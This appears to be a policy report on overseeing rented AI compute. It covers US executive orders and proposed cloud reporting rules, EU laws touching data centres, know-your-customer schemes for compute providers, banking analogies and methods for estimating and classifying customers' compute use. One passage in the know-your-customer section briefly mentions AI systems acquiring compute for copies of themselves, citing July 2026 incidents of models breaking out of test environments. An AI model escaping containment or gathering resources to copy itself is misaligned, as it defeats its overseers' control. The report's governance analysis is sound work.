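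The September proposal would have made the survey a regular requirement. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal also raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which could have extended the rule to clusters spread over neighbouring buildings.

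The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even if the estimate was several times too low, the cost would have been trivial for companies of this size.

But the government would have learned little from the reports about who was using a rented cluster. The bureau had to ask about training activities, security, ownership of the weights and the results of safety tests, which are all questions for a developer. It could have added other topics, but it did not have to ask a cloud company which customers were using its machines.

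The January proposal did concern customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text. Alongside checks on customers' identities, it would have given a provider 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run once the provider knew of it. The report would cover:

- who the customer was and who ultimately owned it
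- roughly how many operations the run would take
- when it would start and finish
- which chips it would use
- how the customer protected its weights.

Commerce could ask for more, and could ban or restrict accounts held by foreign persons who used American clouds for cyberattacks. Under the rule, the answer to most of the five questions would have been at least a partial yes for foreign customers.

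### The two laws behind the order

A president cannot impose duties on companies just by signing an order. Each duty needs a statute behind it, and Biden's order used two.

The cluster reports relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which exists to keep American industry able to supply the armed forces. Section 705 lets the president demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises where this helps to administer the Act. It also expressly allows studies of whether industry can support national defence. Commerce therefore gave a military reason for its interest in AI safety. It said that manufacturers were building AI models into aircraft and intelligence equipment, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure.

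The Act covers "any person", including American companies that deal only with one another. Its power to inspect premises goes further than anything in the AI Act, though neither the order nor the September proposal used it. But section 705 only lets the government gather information, so Commerce could not have used it to order a company to repair a safeguard or halt a training run.

The link to defence is also open to legal challenge. The wording easily covers a single study of the AI industry, but permanent quarterly reports on safety tests fit it less well, and a company could have argued in court that Commerce was using the Act to regulate AI. Most of the Act, including section 705, also expires unless Congress renews it. The term in force when Biden signed the order ended on 30 September 2025.

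Biden based the cloud rule on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as he told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). A president can use this Act after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. An emergency over cyberattacks had already been in place since 2015. The Act then allows controls on transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so it doesn't cover a contract between two wholly American companies.

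This is why the proposed rule exempted accounts held by US persons, provided that everyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it was also a US person. The exemption makes sense in a rule against foreign hackers but is a poor starting point for overseeing frontier models, since all five of the leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates are American or belong to American companies. Commerce would have learned of a large training run by a French start-up but probably not of one by OpenAI.

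### How the duties disappeared, and what is left

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders together. (Some accounts name Executive Order 14179, which followed three days later and told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order.)

A president can revoke an order with a signature, without giving a reason. A final rule would have been harder to remove because Commerce would normally have had to propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court could examine, although the law makes exceptions for foreign affairs. Congress would have had to vote again to remove a duty it had written into a statute. Commerce did not finish the cloud rule in the almost nine months between the end of the comment period and the revocation.

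Part of the cloud rule's legal basis survived. The proposal also drew on *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021), which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that order directs Commerce to propose know-your-customer requirements for cloud services. It does not depend on Biden's order, so Commerce could probably still use it to finalize the identity-check requirement. The requirement to report training runs came from Biden's order and would need a new order or a statute.

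The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an export control, included limited restrictions on cloud access, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A bill to extend export controls to remote use of chips has passed the House of Representatives but is not yet law. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supports the bill. It calls the lack of oversight of commercial clouds a "glaring gap" and points out that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed customer checks.

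Microsoft also wants a law that would make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour. Its president, Brad Smith, was due to renew a call for one on 8 December 2026, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft is itself a large cloud provider, so its lobbying suggests that the law does not already impose this duty.

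### Whether the order showed that cloud reporting works

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester writes that Executive Order 14110 showed reporting by cloud providers to be "operationally feasible". Ansari acknowledges that nobody tested the reports against companies with something to hide. If the claim were right, it would help anyone who wanted to revive the reporting requirement, because legislators could point to a system that had already run.

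The order did show that a government can question developers quickly. The survey went out 88 days after Biden signed the order, and the September notice refers to companies that had already submitted complete information. Some of those companies may have described their own clusters.

The proposed rule requiring cloud companies to report on their customers never took effect, so no company ever had to file a report under it. In early 2024, the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* explained that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, expected the rule to take effect later that year, largely unchanged. But Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives the proposal's current status as "processing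 consultation", the stage it reached when comments closed on 29 April 2024. Ansari also describes the order as having imposed identity checks on cloud companies, when it had only told Commerce to propose them.

Cloud reporting may still be feasible. Heim and colleagues think it is, because providers already keep billing records. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it leaves the administrative problems untested. The proposal required providers to report only what they knew, or had good reason to know, about a customer's work. Nobody found out how much providers would have claimed not to know, or how reliably foreign resellers would have passed on their reports.

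### What other laws tell the authorities

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s in a European data centre for five months, trains a model with 10^26 operations and does not notify the AI Office. Several other authorities have powers over the data centre or its operator. The table applies the five questions to the main EU laws. Each answer applies only to the matters that law regulates.

| EU law | Know who is active? | Receive information? | Have means to check it? | Require changes? | Stop the activity? |
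|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Yes, above 500 kilowatts | Yearly figures on electricity, water and heat | Depends on the country | No | No |
| NIS2 (cybersecurity) | Yes, except in-house data centres | Serious incidents | Yes: inspections and audits | Yes: binding instructions | Partly, as a last resort |
| DORA (technology used in finance) | Partly: suppliers to financial firms | Financial firms' contracts; documents on request | Yes: inspections | Partly: recommendations | Partly: regulators can make banks leave a supplier |
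| GDPR (personal data) | No | Records on request | Yes: audits and visits | Yes | Yes: a ban on processing personal data |
| Digital Services Act (illegal content) | No | Facts about named customers, on order | Yes: inspections | Yes: removal of specific content | Rarely |
| Digital Markets Act (competition) | Partly: Amazon and Microsoft | Compliance reports; documents on request | Yes: inspections | Yes: changes to market conduct | No, short of a break-up for repeated breaches |

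Energy reporting comes closest to revealing the cluster itself. Data centres whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts must report every year to a European database. Each entry gives the operator, the municipality and the site's electricity use. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 500 kilowatts can power about 400 H100s, so any cluster large enough for frontier training would reach the threshold.

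The company's 20,000 chips would use about 87 gigawatt-hours in five months, not counting cooling. Officials would see that consumption as part of an annual total for the whole building, perhaps long after the training had ended. They could not tell from the total whether the machines had trained a model or simulated the climate. In a shared building the operator may not know either, because it supplies power and cooling to tenants who bring their own computers. An authority that wanted a register of large sites could still start from this database, but it would need another way to identify the customers and their work.

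The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud companies and companies that run data centres for others. They have to register, manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller account within 72. For large providers, regulators can inspect premises, order audits and give binding instructions. A provider that noticed someone had stolen a customer's model weights from its data centre would probably have to report the break-in, but it would not have to report a training run that went smoothly.

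NIS2's rules for data centres may not apply to a developer that trains models in its own building, because the recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and operates for itself. NIS2 is also a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

Since 2018, Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations have required cloud services to manage risks and report serious incidents to the data protection regulator. The regulations did not cover data centres as such, which fell under other rules or none. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 proposed adding data centres above one megawatt, or above ten megawatts if they serve only their owner. This would avoid the EU's gap for in-house sites, but British regulators, like those in the EU, would learn about security failures and not about customers' work.

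**Finance.** DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. European regulators have designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The regulators can inspect these companies, demand documents from them and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using a supplier.

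Banks and insurers must also keep a register of their technology contracts and submit it to their regulators. These registers are better evidence than Executive Order 14110 that an authority can systematically collect data on who rents from which cloud. But the data come from the customers, which are all regulated firms with long experience of reporting. The data also do not measure how much compute anyone used. An AI developer's contract to rent 20,000 chips would not be in the register, because the developer is not a financial firm.

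**Personal data.** Under the GDPR, a cloud company usually counts as a "processor", which handles personal data on its customers' instructions. Article 30 requires it to keep a record naming each of these customers and to show the record to the regulator on request. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a customer list. The training data for a large language model almost always include some personal data, so the company with the 20,000 chips should be on the list, among thousands of others. The record would give the category of processing, such as hosting, but not the number of chips. A regulator would also need a reason connected with data protection to ask for the record.

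The GDPR lets regulators order a company to stop an activity. Italy's regulator used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy for about a month. That case concerned OpenAI's handling of personal data. A regulator could not use the same power against a training run merely because the model was dangerous.

**Illegal content.** The Digital Services Act treats cloud storage and computing as hosting. A host is not liable for a customer's illegal material unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. Authorities can order a host to remove specific content or to hand over information about a named customer, but only information it already holds. Authorities therefore need to know which customer to ask about, and they don't know this when someone trains a model in secret. The weights of an ordinary frontier model are also not illegal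 content.

Article 8 of the same Act bans any general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Anyone drafting an EU duty to watch for large training runs would have to comply with this ban. Counting a customer's chips from billing records is probably not monitoring stored information, but examining the customer's files would be.

**Competition.** On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) had acknowledged in June that neither met the Act's numerical thresholds, which count monthly users and so suit a social network better than a service for businesses. The Commission relied instead on a year-long investigation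 of each company. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two are the largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave. Large investments in AI services reinforce this position.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that they will have to make data more portable and let users switch between the software services on their clouds, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A further investigation into how well the Act suits cloud services is still open.

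The Commission can now demand documents from both companies and inspect their premises to enforce these duties. It will learn a lot about contracts, prices and technical obstacles to switching. It has no reason under this law to ask which customer is training a model, and Article 36 largely limits the use of what it collects to the Act's own purposes. So its competition officials could not simply pass a file on Azure's customers to the AI Office. The designation also leaves out Google's cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave, all of which supply compute to leading developers.

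An American inquiry gives some idea of what a competition authority can learn about AI when it asks. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, which they could not refuse to do. Its staff report a year later described in detail the investments, the revenue shares and the developers' commitments to spend money on their partners' clouds. But this was a single study of a few deals, and it was meant to examine money and market power, not to establish what the developers were running on the machines.

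Competition law may also weaken providers as enforcers by making it easier for customers to move between clouds. A developer that loses access to one cloud could then move its work to another more quickly, and it could split a large run among several. An authority that relied on providers to cut off a customer would need to reach all of them at once.

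## Identifying the customers who rent large amounts of computing power

A cloud company can bill a customer without knowing who owns it, where its money comes from or who will use the machines. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require companies to find out. Banks have had to follow such rules for decades, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting them for companies that rent out AI chips. Under this scheme, providers would learn who is training the largest models on rented machines. The weakest part of the scheme is its reporting rules, which would determine how much of this information reaches a public authority.

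### The checks in order

If a start-up wants to rent 20,000 H100s to train a language model, the provider first has to work out whether the job is big enough to fall under the scheme. Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, not in the speed of the cluster. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate operations from a customer's bill without looking at its data or code.

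The starting threshold would be roughly the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Outside estimates put this at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would reach in 29 days. Warnings would go off when the customer had used 50% and 80% of the threshold, and the provider would cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks. Cutoffs should be rare because an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team, which already wants to know that the customer can pay.

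Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry, because better algorithms make smaller runs more capable and better defences make larger ones less worrying. They expected most customers to fall far below or far above it. That is less likely now that inference takes so much compute. A company that ran a popular model on 5,000 H100s would pass the GPT-4 level in under four months without training anything. Anyone who adopts the scheme has to decide over what period to count chip-hours and whether to include those spent on inference.

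Once the start-up is in the scheme, it gives the provider much the same information as it would give a bank to open a business account. This includes proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number, its articles of association and the names of its directors, senior managers and board. For key staff and owners, the provider collects full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. It then checks the details against government registers at home and abroad.

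The provider must also trace the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Egan and Heim borrow the definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it, directly or through others. If five shareholders each own 20% of a company, none meets the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to notice if one of them exercised substantial control.

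Next, the provider compares these names with official lists. They include the US sanctions list, the Entity List of organisations under export restrictions, and the high-risk countries named by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A match with a list is the easy case. Providers would also look for weaker signs of risk:

- board members or managers with ties to a country of concern
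- internet addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to and from it
- funding with no clear source
- a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

The customer also states, in general terms, what it wants the compute for and whether it will sublet any of it. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can hardly verify the answer, because training and inference can both use enormous amounts of compute, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which leaves them technically unable to see a customer's data. A provider can at least compare the answer with the type of cluster ordered, how its chips connect and how many hours the customer has booked.

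The provider keeps a record of every decision to supply or refuse compute above the threshold. It repeats the assessment when something changes, for example if the start-up extends its contract, buys more compute than its project seems to need, or says it is running a finished model when its usage looks like training.

In the last step, reporting, the provider would tell the government only about customers that match a high-risk profile, which the government would define. If the start-up's papers are in order, officials would probably never hear about it. This conflicts with one of the scheme's aims, which is to point officials towards the companies at the cutting edge. An unusually large request is a warning sign, but a developer that only keeps pace with the frontier would not trigger it. The government could fix this by requiring a short notice whenever any customer crosses the threshold,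 whether or not it matches the profile.

Egan and Heim also say that a provider should make sure a real legal entity stands behind the account, because the customer could be an AI system acquiring compute for copies of itself. The incidents of July 2026, in which models broke out of their test environments, make this possibility less remote than it must have seemed in 2023. But a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, far below any threshold designed for frontier training.

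### Whom the different versions would cover

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers, however little computing power they rented. It would have covered a student in Paris renting one small server, but not OpenAI, which rents hundreds of thousands of chips. Egan and Heim's scheme would cover OpenAI but not the student, because it applies to customers with very large projects, whatever their nationality. Only foreign customers with very large projects would fall under both.

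The two approaches can work together, since Commerce was targeting hackers, who need little compute, while Egan and Heim were targeting frontier developers. The technology newsletter Interconnected argued in 2023 that a compute threshold is the wrong tool for keeping out hostile users, because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group running even a tiny workload. Egan and Heim suggest light checks on all cloud accounts, under the order on cloud customers that President Trump signed in 2021, and thorough checks on accounts above the threshold. They think a new executive order would probably be needed to reach companies that use their own machines, such as Google, but the emergency powers behind the 2021 order would not support a new order covering purely domestic dealings.

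California came closest to checking domestic customers. SB 1047, a bill that the state legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
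- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- repeat both checks before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training and running of models promptly.

SB 1047 would have treated American and foreign customers the same. It also included the power to stop a customer's work, which most identity schemes lack. But operators would not have had to trace beneficial owners, and would have had to report information only if the attorney general asked. The bill's definition of a computing cluster would have left out a provider with 90,000 H100s, the same gap as in Biden's executive order.

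Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. That objection did not concern the customer checks, but SB 53, which California enacted a year later, left them out.

### Microsoft's proposals and open-weight models

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (May 2023) proposed three duties, together called KY3C: know your cloud, know your customer and know your content. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud their models run on. For sensitive uses, whichever company dealt directly with the customer would have to know that customer, so the duty could fall on a developer or an app maker as well as on a cloud company. The public would be able to identify AI-generated content from labels. In a list of voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) promised to support an expanded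 know-your-customer concept.

Brad Smith's version, presented on 8 December 2026, is closer to Egan and Heim's. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes that providers identify who obtains "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities and who ultimately controls that access, and check whether later activity suggests evasion or serious misuse. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, the checks would also cover intermediaries. Providers would flag suspicious activity, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*. The plan is a proposal to Congress, and no bill contains it yet.

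| Version | Customers covered | What triggers the check | What an authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | All, American or foreign | Compute equal to a frontier training run | Reports on high-risk customers |
| Proposed US rule, 2024 | Foreign only | Opening or holding an account | Notice of foreign customers' large training runs |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | All | Enough compute for a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Records, on request |
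| Microsoft, 2026 | All, according to risk | Frontier-scale compute or high-risk capabilities | Reports of suspicious activity |

Smith now also presents customer checks as a protection against the misuse of open-weight models. Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to exempt these models from compulsory government testing, although KBY Technologies describes the exemption as covering only open-weight models below the frontier. Nobody can fully withdraw a published model. NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026) explains that Microsoft would therefore apply the checks at the providers that rent out the machines to run it.

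Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a smaller model can, within limits, match a larger one if it gets more computing time for each task. Someone who wanted the best possible performance from an open-weight model might therefore have to rent a lot of chips, and the provider could then ask who they were.

A check that applies only to frontier-scale compute would miss someone who rents much less to run an open-weight model. Renting 32 H100s for a month, for example, would let a person use about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/600 of the GPT-4 threshold. A threshold low enough to catch this person would also catch a great many ordinary businesses. Checking special access to high-risk capabilities doesn't help either if the user has downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. For open-weight models, light identity checks on every customer who rents AI chips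 would help more than thorough checks on a few, but neither would affect someone who owns the hardware.

### What banking teaches

American banks must assess the risk each customer poses and examine those who seem risky more closely. A compute provider could do the same, spending an hour checking a well-known university and several weeks checking a new company with unexplained funding. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports that Microsoft compares its plan to the anti-money-laundering rules that banks adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

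The history is not entirely encouraging. From 1972 to 1985, as Egan and Heim recount, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people broke up larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. (Egan and Heim credit the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which only extended the ban.)

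A developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or providers. This is harder than splitting a cash deposit, because chips in separate clusters exchange results slowly, which makes them much less useful for training a single model. Experiments and inference are easier to split, and they probably take up most of a frontier developer's compute.

Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. These estimates come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has some interest in the problem looking large. The US federal budget for 2024 set aside $229 million for FinCEN, including money for 350 staff, almost nine times the number working on AI safety at the EU's AI Office.

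Nobody knows how much crime banks' checks on their customers prevent, because crimes that people decide not to commit leave no record. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the proceeds of crime. Seizures are only one purpose of the rules, and a ban on anonymous accounts has helped many investigations. Still, banks' experience does not show that a similar scheme for compute would work.

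Compute also differs from banking in several ways, some of which make it easier to regulate. Interconnected counted more than 4,000 American banks but only a handful of clouds that mattered for AI, and those clouds already served banks and knew the compliance rules banks follow. There are more neoclouds now, but a regulator could still visit every provider of frontier-scale compute in a year.

A more serious difference is that training a large model, unlike money laundering, is not a crime. A bank officer who files a report suspects that a customer is hiding the source of its money. A cloud company would have to decide what makes a lawful training run suspicious, and the only clear answers so far concern who the customer is. Banks can also see the amount and recipient of the payments they have to judge, while a cloud company sees how many chip-hours a customer uses and has to guess what they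 are used for.

Banks also have the support of international institutions that compute providers lack. The FATF sets common standards, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim want a similar international body for compute.

### Objections and replies

Customers and providers will object first that the checks invade their privacy. AI companies guard their data and methods closely, and cloud providers advertise that they do not look at customers' data. The scheme requires company papers and billing data but no access to code or training data, so it protects customers' trade secrets well. It protects directors and owners less well, because the provider would store their home addresses and identity numbers. The risk would be greater if many providers each kept their own copy.

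The privacy problem grows when providers share customer information to catch someone who has split a project between them. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It finds only entries that match, so a customer using two shell companies would escape detection unless the providers also compared the companies' owners. American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that sharing information about cyber threats is acceptable, so official guidance or a statute could probably remove this obstacle.

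The cost of checking customers depends heavily on the threshold at which checks are required. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so if checks on a customer of that size cost $100,000, they would add 0.2% to the bill. The 2024 proposal had no threshold for identity checks and would have covered far more accounts, most of them with no connection to AI.

A related complaint is that regulation protects big companies from small ones. Interconnected noted in 2023 that Microsoft and OpenAI, both incumbents, were promoting the idea. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks the latest proposals look like an attempt to keep smaller rivals from catching up. Microsoft answers that large providers would share their screening tools with small ones, and says it is ready to do so. That would reduce the cost, but it would also make small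 providers depend on a competitor for their compliance. A public body could maintain the tools instead. The complaint is less convincing for neoclouds that serve frontier developers, such as Nscale, which can afford to verify the identity of a customer like Anthropic.

Foreign competition is a better reason for caution. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with looser rules, which would reduce American market share and influence over AI. They reply that American companies dominate the market, that the US government could withhold chips from countries that refuse to cooperate, and that diplomacy should come first. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on a baseline, including common triggers for closer checks and minimum standards for verifying owners.

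They also think customer checks compare well with the alternatives. A government can't recall a chip after export, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. A country that wants to keep both its customers and some control over them may therefore prefer monitored cloud access to unrestricted chip sales or a complete ban.

**Shell companies and resellers** can defeat a check that covers only the name on the contract. Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule, due to begin in January 2024, would help by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can no longer expect to find a domestic shell company's owners in FinCEN's register and has to rely on documents from the customer. Egan and Heim also suggest that officials could investigate some customers directly, since few need this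 much compute. This looks more necessary now that domestic companies are exempt.

Resellers make it harder to tell which customers cross the threshold. If ten small customers rent through one reseller, the reseller may cross it although none of them would alone. A single large customer that rents through three resellers may cross it without any provider noticing. Resellers therefore have to identify their own customers, and somebody has to add up the chip-hours each customer rents across resellers. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks, but it assigned nobody to add up the hours.

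Finally, the **exclusion of domestic customers** leaves out most frontier developers and spares American businesses less than it seems to. A provider must still establish that a customer is American before exempting it, and a foreign group can register a company in Delaware. Congress could use a compute threshold to spare ordinary businesses.

### What providers check in 2026

American providers have no general duty to check their customers. They do so mainly because they want to be paid and because sanctions law forbids them to deal with people on the sanctions list or with companies at least half owned by such people. Neither reason requires a provider to ask a solvent customer without sanctioned owners what it intends to train.

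Microsoft says it goes further and, according to KBY Technologies, already applies checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its platform for building software with AI models. KBY's account does not include how many customers are checked thoroughly or how many Microsoft has turned away. Microsoft's offer to lend screening tools to smaller providers suggests that it believes some of them have nothing comparable.

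A know-your-customer duty, even with perfect identity checks, would not settle the most contentious decisions about whom to serve. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on course to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve the Chinese market directly. Microsoft knows who ByteDance is, but whether it should sell to the company is a question of export policy.

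An authority could survey the other providers, as the US Department of Commerce did with AI developers in January 2024. The survey could cover what documents providers collect, how large an order must be before they look for the customer's owners, and how often they have refused a customer.

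## Measuring what rented computing power is used for

A compute provider can usually estimate how much compute a customer has used, and can often make a good guess at whether the customer is training a model or running one, without seeing the customer's code or data. The estimates of quantity are good enough to support a legal threshold, provided the law specifies how to calculate them. The methods for guessing the kind of work have so far succeeded only in small tests. Usage data cannot show what went into a model or how safe it is.

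### What a provider already knows

A provider that has identified its customer also has several kinds of data about what the customer does. The table summarises a survey by Heim and colleagues.

| Level | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most compute a customer can have used |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines are working together, and how hard |
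| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | A closer count of operations, and clues to the kind of work |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Which model it is, and what it learned from |

Billing records are the most dependable evidence, because a provider that gets them wrong loses money or customers. Traffic between machines shows which ones are working on the same task, even if the provider doesn't know what the task is.

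The survey draws on providers' privacy policies, published research, and interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. These companies often already collected cluster and machine data to understand what their customers were running and to tune their services. The sample is small, and the neoclouds have grown greatly since then. A provider that rents out bare machines without its own management software may have no machine-level data.

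### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer or a task has used. The basic formula is:

compute used = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, typically less than half in a large training run, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. (Monitoring software often displays another figure under the same name, the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. That figure can be close to 100% while the chip performs a third of its possible operations.)

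Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in 90 days. It rents H100s and achieves 34% of their peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second.

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 × 10^6 seconds
- 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.61 × 10^21 operations per chip
- 10^26 ÷ (2.61 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000 chips

Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 H100s for the same threshold, period and utilisation, but don't state the peak speed they assumed. Their figure would be right if the chip peaked at about 630 × 10^12 operations per second, or if utilisation were 22%. Even with the slower version of the H100 that Nvidia sells, which peaks at about 756 × 10^12, only 50,000 chips would be needed. The lower figure of 38,000 follows directly from the published speed of the standard chip and is safer to use. A provider that checked only customers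 with at least 60,000 chips would miss one with 40,000, which would pass 10^26 operations after 86 days.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and the type of calculation. The figure of 989 × 10^12 applies to numbers stored in 16 bits. The same chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trained in that format at the same utilisation would need only 19,000 chips. Nvidia's data sheets also quote speeds twice as high again for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. Two honest companies could therefore report compute figures that differ by a factor of two or four for the same rental. Regulators who base a rule on operations have to specify which peak speed to use.

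A provider that has only billing records must also assume a utilisation rate. For 40,000 H100s over 90 days, 20% gives 0.6 × 10^26 operations and 50% gives 1.5 × 10^26, so the assumption alone can determine whether a customer crosses the threshold. A provider can narrow this range by using the counters in AI chips that record the instructions carried out, and by measuring how fast data moves in and out of the chips' memory. Power draw also helps, but it does not rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

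Whichever method the provider uses, the result is an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have divided the compute among many tasks. Compute accounting is therefore better for ruling out a large training run than for proving that one took place. A company whose entire bill corresponds to 10^24 operations cannot have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 on those machines. The limit is nearly useless for the largest customers. At 34% utilisation, the estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would perform 10^26 operations in two days.

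Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total used. A developer may start a run with one provider and finish it with another. If it used 38,000 H100s for 30 days with each of three providers in turn, each provider would count about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and none would count 10^26. But each would see a customer computing fast enough to reach 10^26 within three months, which is reason enough to ask what the project is.

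### Workload classification, step by step

The provider has to classify the work to find out whether a large total of computing power went to one training run or a thousand small jobs. Some of the work may not be AI, since scientists also use AI chips for simulations and studios use them for graphics. Within AI work, Heim and colleagues distinguish design experiments, pre-training, further training and inference.

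A frontier training run would probably be recognisable by its tens of thousands of chips and fairly constant load. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns that reflect how the developer had split up the model, and would send little to the internet. Inference for the public looks different because the load follows demand, and requests and answers constantly travel over the internet.

Their process has four steps:

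1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model within a reasonable time and budget. The list may be short, since most providers specialise in a few types of machine.
2. It runs or simulates known tasks on that hardware, and records the power draw, traffic and chip activity that each produces. Providers with similar machines could pool their recordings.
3. It uses the recordings to set rules for telling tasks apart. These can be simple limits, such as a number of chips and a minimum load, or a machine-learning program called a classifier, which learns the differences from the examples. The provider tests the rules on the data before relying on them.
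4. For each customer that wants or already has such hardware, it completes the identity check and asks what the customer intends to run. It then compares the answer with the automatic classification, and investigates when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

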